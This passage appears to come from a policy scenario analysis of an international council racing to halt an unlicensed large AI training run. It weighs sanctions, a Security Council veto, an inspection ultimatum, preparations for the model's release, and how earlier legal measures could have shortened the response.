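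| 15 June | 1.0 × 10^26 | The run ends if nothing has stopped it |

The council has 62 days left. Sanctions with a 90-day transition period would start on 13 July, four weeks too late. A permanent member of the Security Council is friendly to the host and would veto a resolution. Nobody has evidence of a planned attack, and the panel is only moderately confident about the run, so the case for self-defense is very weak.

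The council therefore rules out force and disruption and makes the host an offer that expires on 21 April. The host must pause the run, admit inspectors and hand over every copy of the partly trained model. In return, members will license the site, resume servicing and offer the host the usual terms for joining. If the host refuses, sanctions on the company, its bankers and the host's technology trade will start the next day, without a transition period.

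If the host accepts on the last day, the model will already have had nearly five times the permitted training. Inspectors would have to search for copies and could never be sure they had found them all. If the host refuses, members should expect the run to finish and use the remaining eight weeks to prepare for the model's release, for example by warning the agencies that protect computer networks and public health, and by telling companies that they are not allowed to use the model.

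With newer chips that did twice as much work per watt, the run would end on 23 April, two days after the offer expired. Members spent most of the time trying to prove what the chips were doing, so faster meetings would not solve this. They could avoid that step with a law forbidding their citizens and companies from working at any large cluster that has refused inspection, whatever its use. The first orders to the engineers could then have gone out on 8 February, 22 days before the run began instead of 35 days after.
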